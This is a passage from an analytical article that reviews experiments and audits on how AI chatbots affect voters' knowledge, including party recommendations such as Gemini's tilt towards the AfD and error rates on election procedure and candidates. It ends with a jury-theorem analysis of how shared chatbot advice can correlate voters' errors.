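BallotBot cut errors on the in-depth questions by more than half, raising the number of correct answers by 18%. It didn't reduce errors on the basic questions, where the guide's readers could see the answer near the top of the page, and its users took about five seconds longer on those. Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot saved about seven seconds, or 10%, on each in-depth question. That saving falls to about 4% and is no longer statistically significant when they use the logarithm of the time, which gives less weight to a few very slow people.

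The chatbot also seemed to make the task less daunting for some of the people who needed help most. The researchers asked participants how much money they would want for answering one more question. Among those who knew little about their proposition beforehand, BallotBot users asked for about 41 cents and guide readers for 47. Among people without a college education, the figures were 33 and 45 cents. Both differences appeared only when participants had been told their quiz scores, and the second comes from just 123 people. Still, they support the premise that chatbots reduce the effort of getting information, at least for people who can see that the tool works.

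A long official document is easy for a chatbot to improve on, and most people who want to know something would use a search engine instead. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports a randomized trial by the UK's AI Security Institute that compared chatbots with search engines. The 1,147 participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a general chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

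Researching with a chatbot or a search engine made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the gain from research was 0.26 and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers treat the tools as equivalent, which is a little too strong, because the interval allows for chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to one and a half times as effective. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average and search users 19.8, a much smaller time saving than some voters described when they used Claude or ChatGPT for a whole ballot.

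Researching these topics also moved people's opinions towards progressive positions, equally with search engines and chatbots. A shift in the same direction among chatbot users is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is slanted, unless researchers compare the chatbot with what the same people would have read elsewhere.

American results are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments, on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, but not substantially more than people with Google Search, although engaging directly with ChatGPT did improve comprehension compared with Google. A chatbot thus seems to help voters who would otherwise have searched the web only a little, and to help those who would have looked nothing up more.

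The political scientists Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi tested a chatbot on people who might not have searched at all. Their three experiments, published in the journal PNAS in December 2025, involved nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 with no party affiliation. The largest, with 2,000 participants, took place close to the 2024 election. The chatbot talked with users about their own priorities and drew its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Participants' knowledge of where the parties stood rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on other issues, according to Macdonald (2026) in a University of Toronto news article.

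This pattern is useful for correct voting because the issues a voter cares about matter most in deciding which party fits. A 13-point gain on those issues is more useful than the same gain spread over every topic in a civics test. A printed guide has to cover the same topics for everyone.

### Feeling informed

Better answers and a stronger sense of being informed do not always go together. Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026), in *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, ran three experiments with copies of StemWijzer, the Dutch voting questionnaire. Earlier research had found that users struggle to understand about one statement in five and usually guess at the meaning instead of looking it up. Kamoen and colleagues therefore added a chatbot that explained terms, described current policy and listed arguments for and against each statement.

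In the first experiment, before the 2023 parliamentary election, 93 students used the questionnaire with or without the chatbot. Those with the chatbot felt better informed to vote, with an average rating of 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the others. On a seven-question test of facts, they averaged 3.1 correct answers and the others averaged 3.0. A second experiment, with 144 people approached in places such as hairdressers and tattoo shops, also found that chatbot users felt they knew more but showed no significant gain in factual knowledge. *I Need a CAVAA* (2022), an earlier study by Kamoen and Liebrecht, found a factual gain, but its two versions of the questionnaire also differed in layout.

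The information might have helped people just as much without the chatbot. In the third experiment, 159 people used either the chatbot or ordinary buttons that opened the same kinds of information. The two groups did not differ in perceived or factual knowledge, and people with the buttons opened most kinds of information more often. With samples this small, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The chatbot was also much more limited than ChatGPT. Humans wrote all its answers, and it used AI only to recognise what the user was asking. It responded correctly to 48% of typed questions in the first experiment and 28% in the third.

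In the first experiment, people with the chatbot answered "neutral" or skipped a statement 14% of the time, compared with 19% for those without it. This difference could have changed the questionnaire's advice. StemWijzer counts a neutral answer when it matches users with parties but leaves out a skipped one, so people who use the two interchangeably can get a distorted ranking. Helping users understand a statement might therefore improve the match even if they soon forget the explanation. The researchers could not check this because they did not have access to individual answers.

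BallotBot does not seem to have made people more doubtful of their wrong answers, which is what matters for a voter whom a chatbot has misinformed. Ash and colleagues found that its users were about half as likely as the guide's readers to give a wrong answer to an in-depth question and be highly certain of it, and they take this as better judgment of one's own performance. But wrong answers overall also fell by slightly more than half, so there were fewer mistakes to be certain about. Users who did make a mistake were probably about as sure of themselves as readers of the guide who made one.

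### What people remember, and how much they leave to the tool

BallotBot's advantage had disappeared a week later, when people who had used the chatbot and people who had used the guide both got about 66% of the questions right without their sources. It is unclear how much either group had learned, because the study had no comparison group that used neither source. The UK trial retested people only in the same session, so it did not measure lasting knowledge.

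Few participants studied further on their own, which is about what Downs's reasoning would predict. At the end of the first survey, 12% of BallotBot's users clicked through to the same kind of source on another proposition, compared with 7% of the guide's readers. Everybody could keep using their source over the following week, and the researchers sent a reminder with a link, but only 14% of BallotBot's users and 13% of the guide's readers opened their source again.

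BallotBot users who returned scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than those who did not, but they did not explain their voting intentions significantly better. Returning guide readers scored no higher than other guide readers, but GPT-4 rated their written explanations 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. Ash and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may help people understand a policy well enough to answer questions about it, but not well enough to justify a decision. The evidence for this is thin because participants chose whether to return, and those who returned to BallotBot were older and more often Democrats than those who did not.

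The messages people sent to BallotBot show more directly how much they relied on it. Of 6,805 messages, 2,376 (35%) contained a quiz question that the participant had copied and pasted. Only 31 included the answer options as well. Pasting made sense because the quiz paid for correct answers, whether or not participants understood them. It may help explain why people scored higher with the chatbot open but had no advantage a week later. But BallotBot's users remembered no less than people who had to find the answers in the guide, so copying did no visible harm compared with reading.

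*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) analyses 397 political conversations with a chatbot and finds that users' engagement was more closely tied to learning than the chatbot's explanations were. People who ask follow-up questions may simply learn more from any source. But if engagement itself causes the learning, a voter who argues with the answers will learn more than one who only asks for a summary.

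How much forgetting matters depends on when people use the chatbot. A voter who fills in a mail ballot at home can keep the chatbot open, so the 89% in the table is more relevant to that vote than the 66%. Lasting knowledge is useful for other things, such as noticing when a chatbot gets a fact wrong or judging next year whether a politician kept a promise.

None of these experiments tested what happens when a voter asks the chatbot which candidate to choose and lets it weigh the issues. That voter may never learn which issue decided the recommendation, whereas a voter who copies a question about rent control into the chatbot still makes their own decision about rent control.

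### Whether they vote differently

The informative chatbots have had little visible effect on votes. BallotBot's users were no more likely to vote on their proposition or for president, and none of the differences in yes votes was statistically significant. Velez, Green and Sevi likewise found little effect on party preference or voting intention. The abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions*, reports weaker effects on vote preferences and party evaluations than on knowledge.

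The BallotBot result is much less certain than "no effect" suggests. Only 218 to 262 people reported a vote on each proposition. Support rose by an estimated 9 points for both rent control (95% interval about −5 to +22) and criminal penalties (−3 to +21). Both intervals include zero, but they also include changes large enough to decide most referendums.

Counting yes votes can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose that out of 100 users, ten switch from no to yes and eight switch from yes to no, each moving to the side that fits their own values. Eighteen more people now vote correctly, but support for the measure rises by only two points. A chatbot could therefore greatly increase correct voting even if an experiment found no effect on the result. A chatbot that misled people in both directions could also leave the total unchanged while making votes worse.

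### The missing measure of correct voting

No experiment covered here measured correct voting directly. The closest, described in Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, tested an AI voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. The preregistered experiment involved 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. One group used the AI guide, and the other used whatever source of election information they preferred. The AI guide group chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than the other group did.

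This is a gain in congruence, and the best experimental sign so far that a chatbot can bring votes closer to voters' values. The comparison is also demanding, because people in the other group could use their favourite source. But Stanford Impact Labs does not give the size of the effect, so it could be trivial or large. A summary of the same research, *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), mentions trust, higher intentions to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party, but not alignment. Alignment can also rise because people adjust their opinions to match their candidate's, unless researchers measure it against opinions recorded beforehand.

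Users also rated the AI guide as accurate and unbiased, which is evidence that they trusted it but doesn't show that it was accurate. People who become more likely to say they intend to vote may not become more likely to do so. BallotBot had no effect on reported turnout, though 85% of the guide group said they had voted on their proposition, which left limited room for an increase.

Researchers could test directly whether a chatbot improves correct voting by adding one step to the BallotBot experiment. After the election, they could give all participants Lau and Redlawsk's briefing-book test, with the strongest arguments on both sides of the measure. If fewer chatbot users than guide readers wanted to change their vote, the chatbot would have helped more people vote correctly by their own judgment. Some participants might stand by their vote out of pride and be counted as having voted correctly,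 but that should affect both groups about equally.

### Why people might learn more and vote the same way

If the effect on votes really is close to zero, that may be because most people had already chosen correctly. A tenant who wants lower rents may already know that a measure would allow more rent control, and perhaps which groups support it. Learning what share of Californians live under rent control would improve that tenant's quiz score but give them no reason to change sides. Lupia's insurance study suggests that a single cue can be enough for voters to choose correctly.

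The other explanation is that what people learn does not affect how they vote. They may vote out of party loyalty or distrust, or settle on a candidate first and learn facts afterwards. Sevi suggests that the young people in the PNAS study learned where the parties stood but may not have wanted to align with either because American politics is so polarized. She expects that repeating the study in Canada might show more change in people's choices.

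If people had already chosen correctly, the chatbot had little to improve and did no harm by leaving their votes unchanged. If knowledge does not affect how people vote, many incorrect votes remain and more facts will not fix them. Researchers could test the two explanations by working out beforehand whose intended vote fits their stated views. Under the first explanation, the people whose vote does not fit should be the ones who change it. Under the second, they should learn as much as everyone else but still vote as they intended.

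Lau and colleagues scored many votes as incorrect, so it is unlikely that everyone in these studies had already chosen well. They also found that political knowledge made almost no difference to correct voting among people with no party. This fits the PNAS result, because all the participants in that study were unaffiliated, and it makes the second explanation somewhat more plausible for those participants. However, an unaffiliated person can still vote for the same party every time and be right to do so.

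What voters learn may also fail to affect their vote because they never compare the parties overall. People who know two parties' positions on ten issues still have to weigh those issues against each other to work out which party is closer to them. A fixed questionnaire does that for them, which may be why the one Germann and colleagues tested moved undecided British voters towards their top-ranked party, even though it explained little about policy. If the comparison is the missing step, a chatbot that recommends a party could improve votes more than one that only informs, but it would also do more damage when its recommendation was wrong.

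### From curated to general chatbots

BallotBot, the PNAS chatbot and the Ballotpedia guide were all curated. Limiting a chatbot to vetted documents makes it less likely to invent a position or repeat a claim from a partisan website. An official guide to ballot measures also contains an impartial analysis, along with arguments and rebuttals from both sides, so the chatbot's designers did not have to decide for themselves what counted as balanced.

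Curation limits what a chatbot can answer. BallotBot gave no answer to 746 messages, or 11%, often because the guide did not contain the information. A curated tool may be unable to tell a voter who is paying for a campaign, or what happened after another state passed a similar law, if its documents leave that out. Somebody also has to compile the documents, and a water board race may have none worth compiling. Curation therefore works best where good material already exists, and voters often have less need for a chatbot there.

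Participants who had BallotBot open still got about 11% of in-depth questions and 19% of basic ones wrong. Some of those mistakes were surely their own, since people who read the guide did equally badly on the basic questions.

The Stanford team plans to test whether curation still makes a difference. It is working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose assistant uses sources such as Ballotpedia, Democracy Works and Congress.gov to answer questions about a voter's ballot. The researchers will compare the assistant's accuracy and neutrality with those of leading general models, and record which election questions each answers.

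General chatbots have improved since the 2024 experiments. In late 2025, States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers to voters' questions and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. It found none in a second round of tests in early 2026, though the answers were still often incomplete and did not consistently direct voters to official state sources. The questions concerned subjects such as registration, which have official answers, so the lack of errors is weak evidence of how well a chatbot describes a candidate for county judge.

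The UK trial is the best guide to general chatbots because its participants used general models, but it too is dated. Its chatbots did not search the web, and many search engines now place AI summaries above their results, so a repeat of the trial would partly compare one language model with another. The trial also covered national issues, on which models have plenty of training text. If newer models are more accurate, users should do at least as well on such issues now, but the trial is not evidence that they would do as well in a low-information race.

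Tests of the newest models mostly examine their answers rather than their users. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) sent 2,400 prompts about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish, to consumer chatbots from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Atkinson and Saproza tested Gemini's recommendations using survey profiles of German voters, who never saw the advice. These tests can find errors far more cheaply than an experiment with voters, but they cannot show whether anyone believes or acts on the errors.

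The participants also differ from ordinary users. In the BallotBot study, 80% were highly educated and 54% were Democrats, and researchers paid them to use a source they had not chosen. People who open ChatGPT on their own have a question they want answered, probably about something they have not yet decided, so their votes may be easier to change than those of people in an experiment. They can also ask a general chatbot how they should vote, a question BallotBot was not built to answer.

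## How well chatbot recommendations fit voters' stated policy views

Atkinson and Saproza asked Google's Gemini which party each of 6,022 German voters should choose. The German Longitudinal Election Study had surveyed these voters after the federal election of February 2025. Germans cast one vote for a local candidate and one for a party, and Gemini was asked about the party vote.

The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview six numbers about each voter: a position on each of the three issues in the earlier worked example (taxes, immigration and climate) and the importance of each issue. They uploaded the numbers in 354 tables of about 20 voters each and asked the model to fill in the last column with the one party each voter should support, and to write nothing else. The paper also lists the party each person had voted for as a column in the data file, though elsewhere it describes the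 input as only preferences and priorities. Even if Gemini did receive that column, it can't have relied on it much, because it named the party people had voted for only about a third of the time.

Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini's advice with each person's actual vote and with an "expert model" that always picks the party with the highest congruence. The model applies the congruence formula to party positions from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place parties on policy scales. Gemini could therefore match the expert model's congruence but not exceed it.

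Following Gemini's advice would have moved just over half of the voters to a party closer to their views. Just over a third had already voted for the party it recommended, and just over 12% would have moved to a more distant one. When the advice differed from the vote, the recommended party was the closer match about four times in five. More than half of these voters had therefore not chosen the party closest to them on the three issues, which left Gemini plenty of room to improve on their choices.

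Congruence rose by 7.84 on average, equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. That average includes people whose congruence stayed the same or fell, so those who gained must have gained about twice the average.

Gemini did less well against the expert model, naming the same party for 68% of voters and a worse match for the other 32%. A random pick among the seven parties would have matched the expert model's choice about 14% of the time, so Gemini was clearly doing something like policy matching, but with many mistakes.

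### The tilt towards the AfD

Gemini's mistakes favoured some parties over others. It recommended the AfD, a far-right party, to 29% of voters, while the expert model recommended it to 19% or 20% (the paper gives both figures), a difference of about 10 percentage points. Only 15% of the sample said they had voted for the AfD, compared with its official result of about 21%, so the survey probably missed some AfD voters or some of them hid their vote. This gap doesn't explain why Gemini recommended the AfD more often than the expert model did, because both worked from the same policy answers.

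Gemini almost never recommended the two smaller parties, the far-left Die Linke and the BSW, which combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration. Die Linke received under 2% of Gemini's recommendations, compared with 5% of the expert model's.

Most of the mismatches stayed within the same political bloc. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the expert model matched with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) or the pro-market FDP, and most of Die Linke's missing recommendations went to the Social Democrats (SPD). The main exception was a sizeable group whom the expert model matched with the SPD but Gemini matched with the CDU/CSU.

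A chatbot that recommends the wrong party within a bloc may only slightly worsen the fit with a voter's policy views but still greatly affect who governs. The other parties refused to form a coalition with the AfD after the 2025 German election, so a vote that moves from the CDU/CSU to the AfD makes a conservative-led government harder to form.

Chance doesn't explain the tilt either. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole test, 15% of voters got a different party from the first time, but each party's share of the recommendations was almost identical. The AfD received about 29% both times.

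The cause is unknown. Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who oppose immigration towards the AfD. It may also have used a directional rule, which favours parties with strong positions on the voter's side of an issue. But a directional rule should also have helped Die Linke among left-wing voters, and the opposite happened. Another explanation suggested in the paper fits both results better. The AfD gets a great deal of media coverage, so it probably appears more often in the training text than the two small parties do. According to Erikson's article in Tech Policy Press, the Dutch data protection authority found a similar pattern in the municipal elections of March 2026, with chatbots recommending local parties significantly less often than national ones.

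A data-handling mistake is also possible. The paper's list of survey questions and its prompt label the tax scale in opposite directions. According to a footnote, the researchers reversed the answers, which would make them match the prompt if they did so before uploading the tables. Otherwise, the data given to Gemini would have shown people who wanted more social services as wanting lower taxes. Gemini's answers would then probably have matched the expert model's much less often than they did, so the researchers most likely reversed the data in time.

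### From closer policies to a correct vote

Greater congruence on three issues does not necessarily mean more correct voting. People who had voted for Die Linke or the BSW had the most to gain from Gemini's advice, about 9 to 10 points more than CDU/CSU voters after adjustment for age, education and similar traits. They may have chosen badly, but someone who voted for the BSW because it opposed sending weapons to Ukraine had a policy reason that none of the three questions covers. Following Gemini's advice would have moved that voter to a party closer on taxes but further away on weapons for Ukraine, the issue that decided the vote.

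The predicted gain was also 43% higher for voters with the least political interest than for those with the most, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated, which is encouraging for the hopeful argument. The less interested and less educated voters gained more because their own votes fitted their stated views less well to begin with. Gemini's advice was no better for them, since its shortfall from the expert model did not depend on interest or education.

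Some of that poor fit may come from the survey rather than the vote. If a person with little interest in politics answers carelessly, their actual vote will often look distant from those answers. Gemini will recommend a party that matches the answers, and the formula will record a gain even though no vote has become more correct. Careless answers are probably more common among people who rarely think about policy, so they could produce part of the 43% difference. However, the survey took place after the election, and some people may have adjusted their stated views to the party they had just supported, which would make their votes look better than they were.

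Gemini received the voters as rows in tables of 20, whereas real voters would ask for advice individually. Processing voters in batches may have made Gemini less careful, or led it to compare them with each other. The tables also described voters in numbers, which few people would use to describe themselves to a chatbot. The instruction to write only a party name ruled out a refusal, a shortlist or an explanation that the voter could question.

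BBC Wales ran a test closer to an ordinary conversation before the May 2026 election for the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Its reporters posed as three fictional voters and consulted ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok. For two of the voters, the chatbots generally gave similar recommendations that fitted their assigned political beliefs. The third, Lauren, was a floating voter who drove a lorry, rented a flat and worried about the cost of living and the health service. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, while Grok chose Reform UK, a party of the populist right. Neither answer is clearly wrong, because almost nothing about which policies Lauren wants can be inferred from her worries. A chatbot has to guess most of her views to name a party for her, and the German test did not measure this kind of guessing.

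The expert benchmark is open to dispute too. The ratings date from 2024, before the campaign, and a voter's 8 on immigration may not mean the same as an expert's 8 for a party. Some of the 32% are probably near-ties, where Gemini's choice fit the voter almost as well as the best match and slightly different ratings would have put it first. A benchmark built on the parties' own answers, like the Wahl-O-Mat's, might give a different error rate and a different tilt.

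The test also covers only one model. Google had released Gemini 3.5 Flash by June 2026, five months before the paper appeared, and other companies' chatbots may lean in other directions. None of the German voters saw the advice, so the gains are calculated as if everyone had followed it. The Ballotpedia guide tested by Stanford Impact Labs is better evidence of whether voters follow advice, since its users were real voters who reported their choices. However, the guide was a curated tool.

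### Errors about how to vote

Even a perfect matching rule gives bad advice when the facts are wrong. In the earlier example with two invented parties, a chatbot that placed Party A at 11 on taxes instead of 9 would have wrongly recommended Party B. Mistakes about voting procedure can also prevent a voter from casting a valid ballot for the right party.

Several groups tested general chatbots on voting procedure in 2026, and their error rates vary mainly because they asked different questions and counted errors differently. States United asked basic questions, such as when the election is and how to vote by mail. ISD added questions about exceptions and recent changes in ten states, chosen partly because their rules had changed or were being contested in court. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a test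 of seven AI services by the group Innovating for the Public Good. The test covered 63 close races for Congress and governor, using questions worded from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

| Test | Chatbots | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | Free ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews | Any claim that contradicted official state sources | 0% |
| ISD, June, in English | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark | Outdated or false information | 12% |
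| The same answers | The same six | Outdated, false or incomplete information | 29% |
| Gardner, October | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features | A stated fact that was outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| The same answers | The same seven | A mistake that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step | 5.9% |

The 0% rate is an improvement on early 2024, when volunteer and expert testers rated about half of the answers from leading models inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One model answered that Californians could vote by text message. The fall from States United's own rates of 7% to 8% in late 2025 is harder to interpret, because States United asked three questions in six states in the first round and a wider set in three states in the second.

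Recent changes in the law caused many of the mistakes that ISD found. Arizona voters whose ballot signature does not match the one on file have five calendar days after election day to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days in at least some answers, and a voter who relied on it and waited until the sixth calendar day would lose their vote. All six models, in English or Spanish, said that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot over a missing or incorrect date on the envelope, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. These mistakes are understandable, since old pages stay online after a rule changes.

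GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ISD's English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The other four models ranged from 61% to 66%. Across all six, the figure fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out exceptions and deadlines. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

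Voters can't rely on any one brand of chatbot to be the most accurate. About a third of Claude's answers to Gardner's voting questions were false or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. But *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports an error rate of 46% for ChatGPT and 9% for Grok in a British test by Demos before the Scottish election in May. Of all answers in that test, 34.1% contained factual errors, including a wrong election date and false information about voter identification, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The two tests used different questions at different times, and companies update their models often, so a ranking may be out of date by election day.

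Voters would catch many of these mistakes by checking the official website, but ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39% of States United's tests. It did so in 88% of answers to the question of where to find the nearest polling place.

### Errors about candidates

A chatbot can't recommend a candidate who is missing from its information about the race. In the States United round where it made no factual errors, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for 88.9% of questions about governors' races, 35.7% of those about attorney general races and 28.6% of those about secretary of state races. Google's written summaries omitted at least one candidate in 44.4% of answers about governors' races. States United did not count omissions as errors, so ChatGPT's error rate in the table is still 0%.

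The task was harder because candidates were still entering the races in January and February. Every written answer about Arizona's governor's race, which had at least nine declared candidates, was incomplete. Lists should improve once officials have settled the ballot. Leaving out a candidate with no chance of winning matters less than leaving out a contender, but both count equally in the published rates.

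BBC Wales found similar problems days before an election, when the candidate lists were final, but it did not calculate an error rate. Many of the chatbots' lists were correct but incomplete. ChatGPT and Meta AI named people who were not on the official lists, and Copilot put a town in the wrong constituency. Gemini's list of people who might "usually" stand in one constituency included Hefin David, a former member who died in 2025. All six chatbots explained the new voting system correctly. That system applied to all of Wales, and journalists had presumably written about it at length, whereas each candidate list applied to one constituency.

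False claims about a candidate can do more harm than omissions. In Demos's test, chatbots invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal. A voter who believed an invented scandal might reject the candidate who best fitted their views, and would have no reason to think the chatbot had made a mistake.

### Errors about policy and political news

Error rates differ widely between tests of what chatbots say about policy, even when the tests cover many of the same chatbots. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to questions about politics, the economy and other news. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The rate for answers about elections was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy,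 Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,100 questions about same-day BBC News stories over two weeks in February. The best systems got more than 90% right. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reports 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 95.0% for Grok 4.

Much of the difference probably comes from the form of the answers. Suzgun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, each about one detail in a news story. Forum AI let the chatbots write freely and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single false date, number or attribution. If long answers make 20 separate claims each, and every claim has a 98% chance of being right, about a third of the answers will contain an error. Many of those errors would not affect anyone's vote. One of Forum AI's examples is a stock price off by a few dollars, but another is a claim that health insurance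 premiums in Arkansas were rising by at least 65%, when the average approved increase was 22%.

Forum AI also used AI judges to score the answers. Their scores matched those of an expert panel 86% of the time, so a rate as low as ChatGPT's 9% could include many scoring mistakes. The group's most widely quoted figure, that 90% of election answers were flawed, is a poor measure of accuracy because it combines factual errors with partisan slant and poor choice of sources.

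In Forum AI's test, 90% of Gemini's slanted answers to election questions leaned left. In a German test, however, Google's chatbot recommended a far-right party too often. The tests differed in country, task and perhaps model version, but together they suggest that the political tone of a chatbot's answers may not reliably predict which party it will recommend.

Mistakes about a party's policies affect a recommendation most directly, but none of the tests here gives a separate error rate for them. BBC Wales found a few such mistakes. Meta AI misrepresented the Liberal Democrats' income tax plans and often left out other parties' important policies. Atkinson and Saproza cite research in which chatbots struggled to place German parties correctly, as judged by the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers.

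Gardner comes closest to measuring how often chatbots misdescribe candidates' policies, but the questions also covered voting rules, likely winners and controversies, along with candidates' platforms and comparisons between candidates. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Campaign websites supplied only 4.6% of the citations and local or regional news 17%, so what a chatbot reports about a candidate's policies may depend heavily on what local journalists have covered. Gardner tested only some of the most closely watched races in the country, and none of the tests discussed here measured how accurately a chatbot describes a candidate's views in a low-information race.

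## Similar choices, correlated errors and the election result

Gemini's advice would have improved the match for most of the German voters, but it tilted towards the AfD. Advice can therefore improve most individual votes and still distort an election, depending on how voters' errors add up.

### Three meanings of "more alike"

The worry that chatbots will make voters more alike may refer to votes concentrating on fewer parties, voters erring in the same direction, or everyone depending on one source. Each can happen without the other two.

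Political scientists measure concentration with the effective number of parties,

*N* = 1 / Σ *s*ⱼ²

where *s*ⱼ is party *j*'s share of the vote. Four equal parties give an *N* of 4, while shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% give about 2.4. Suppose voters who know nothing about four parties pick one at random, so that *N* is 4. Each voter then works out, from sources of their own, which party suits them, and 60% turn out to prefer the same one. *N* falls to 2.4 because people have stopped making mistakes. Convergence is therefore not evidence of harm by itself.

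Errors in the same direction can change who wins without changing *N*. If fully informed voters would choose party A over party B by 55% to 45%, and mistakes move 10 points from A to B, B wins by the same margin and *N* is still 1.98. Such errors don't require a shared adviser, since people who judge competence from faces make the same mistake about a candidate without consulting anyone.

If everyone relied on one chatbot that always named the party closest to the user's views, their votes would be as varied as their opinions. Some of a flawed chatbot's errors also offset each other. For example, the errors that varied between Gemini's two runs would mostly cancel out in a large electorate, but the tilt would remain.

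### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic account of how errors cancel is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Goodin and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic aspects of representative government*, list its assumptions. One of two options is correct, and each voter picks it with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. The votes are independent of each other, and everybody votes for the option they believe to be correct. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

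*P* = Σ C(*n*, *h*) × *p*ʰ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from *h* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *h* is the number of correct votes, and C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose which *h* voters cast them. The sum covers every outcome in which the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones. *P* rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If *p* is 0.55, the majority is right 57% of the time with three voters, about 84% with 101, and about 99.9% with 1,001.

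Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time would choose wrongly about once in eight billion decisions. They take this as a sign that the theorem's assumptions are wrong, because real democracies make mistakes.

They mostly blame the assumption of independence. A secret ballot keeps voters from copying each other's votes, but the votes can still be correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and stops them from talking to each other. If they all use the same published data, and the data make the banks look healthier than they are, most of them will be wrong. If one economist is wrong, it is more likely that the data were misleading and that the others are wrong too. Krishna Ladha had shown in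 a series of papers from 1992 that shared information usually correlates votes, even among people who never influence each other directly.

Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a weaker theorem that allows for such common causes. A larger group is still more reliable than a smaller one, but its reliability approaches a limit below certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), that limit is the probability that the shared facts point voters the right way, plus half the probability that they point neither way. A million people who have read the same misleading article are thus about as reliable as the article. If the shared evidence is good, however, the whole electorate benefits.

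All these theorems require a correct answer that does not depend on the votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a presidential election is ambiguous, because the question could be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. A race for county treasurer, where voters mostly want the same qualities, comes close to having one right answer, but a contest between parties with different values does not, so it needs a separate calculation.

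### When everyone wants the same thing

In a hypothetical large electorate choosing a treasurer, voters who decide independently each pick the better candidate with probability *p* = 0.55. The rest, a share *a* of the electorate, follow one chatbot, which recommends the same candidate to everyone and is right in 90% of such races.

When the chatbot is wrong, the only correct votes come from people who decide for themselves, and they make up (1 − *a*) × *p* of the total. This falls below one half, and the worse candidate wins, if

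*a* > 1 − 1/(2*p*)

When *p* is 0.55, the threshold is about 9%. Goodin and Spiekermann give the same threshold, (*p* − 0.5)/*p*, for an electorate in which some people copy an opinion leader. When the share of copiers is above it, the majority of a very large electorate is exactly as reliable as the leader.

| Share following the chatbot | Average accuracy of a vote | Correct votes when the chatbot is right | Correct votes when it is wrong | Risk that the worse candidate wins |
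|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 55% | 55% | Near 0% |
| 5% | 57% | 57% | 52% | Near 0% |
| 20% | 62% | 64% | 44% | 10% |
| 50% | 73% | 78% | 28% | 10% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

When 20% of voters follow the chatbot, the average accuracy of a vote rises from 55% to 62% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.62). But the electorate, which used to be right almost every time, now elects the worse candidate in one race out of ten. If more people follow the chatbot, the average vote keeps getting more accurate, while the risk of electing the worse candidate stays at 10%.

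The threshold is lower in close races, at about 2% when *p* is 0.51, 17% when *p* is 0.6 and 29% when *p* is 0.7. Perhaps 3% to 7% of adults asked a chatbot whom to vote for in 2026, and some of them surely ignored the answer. If 5% of voters followed the same wrong advice, they would change the result only where the better candidate would otherwise have received less than about 52.6% of the vote.

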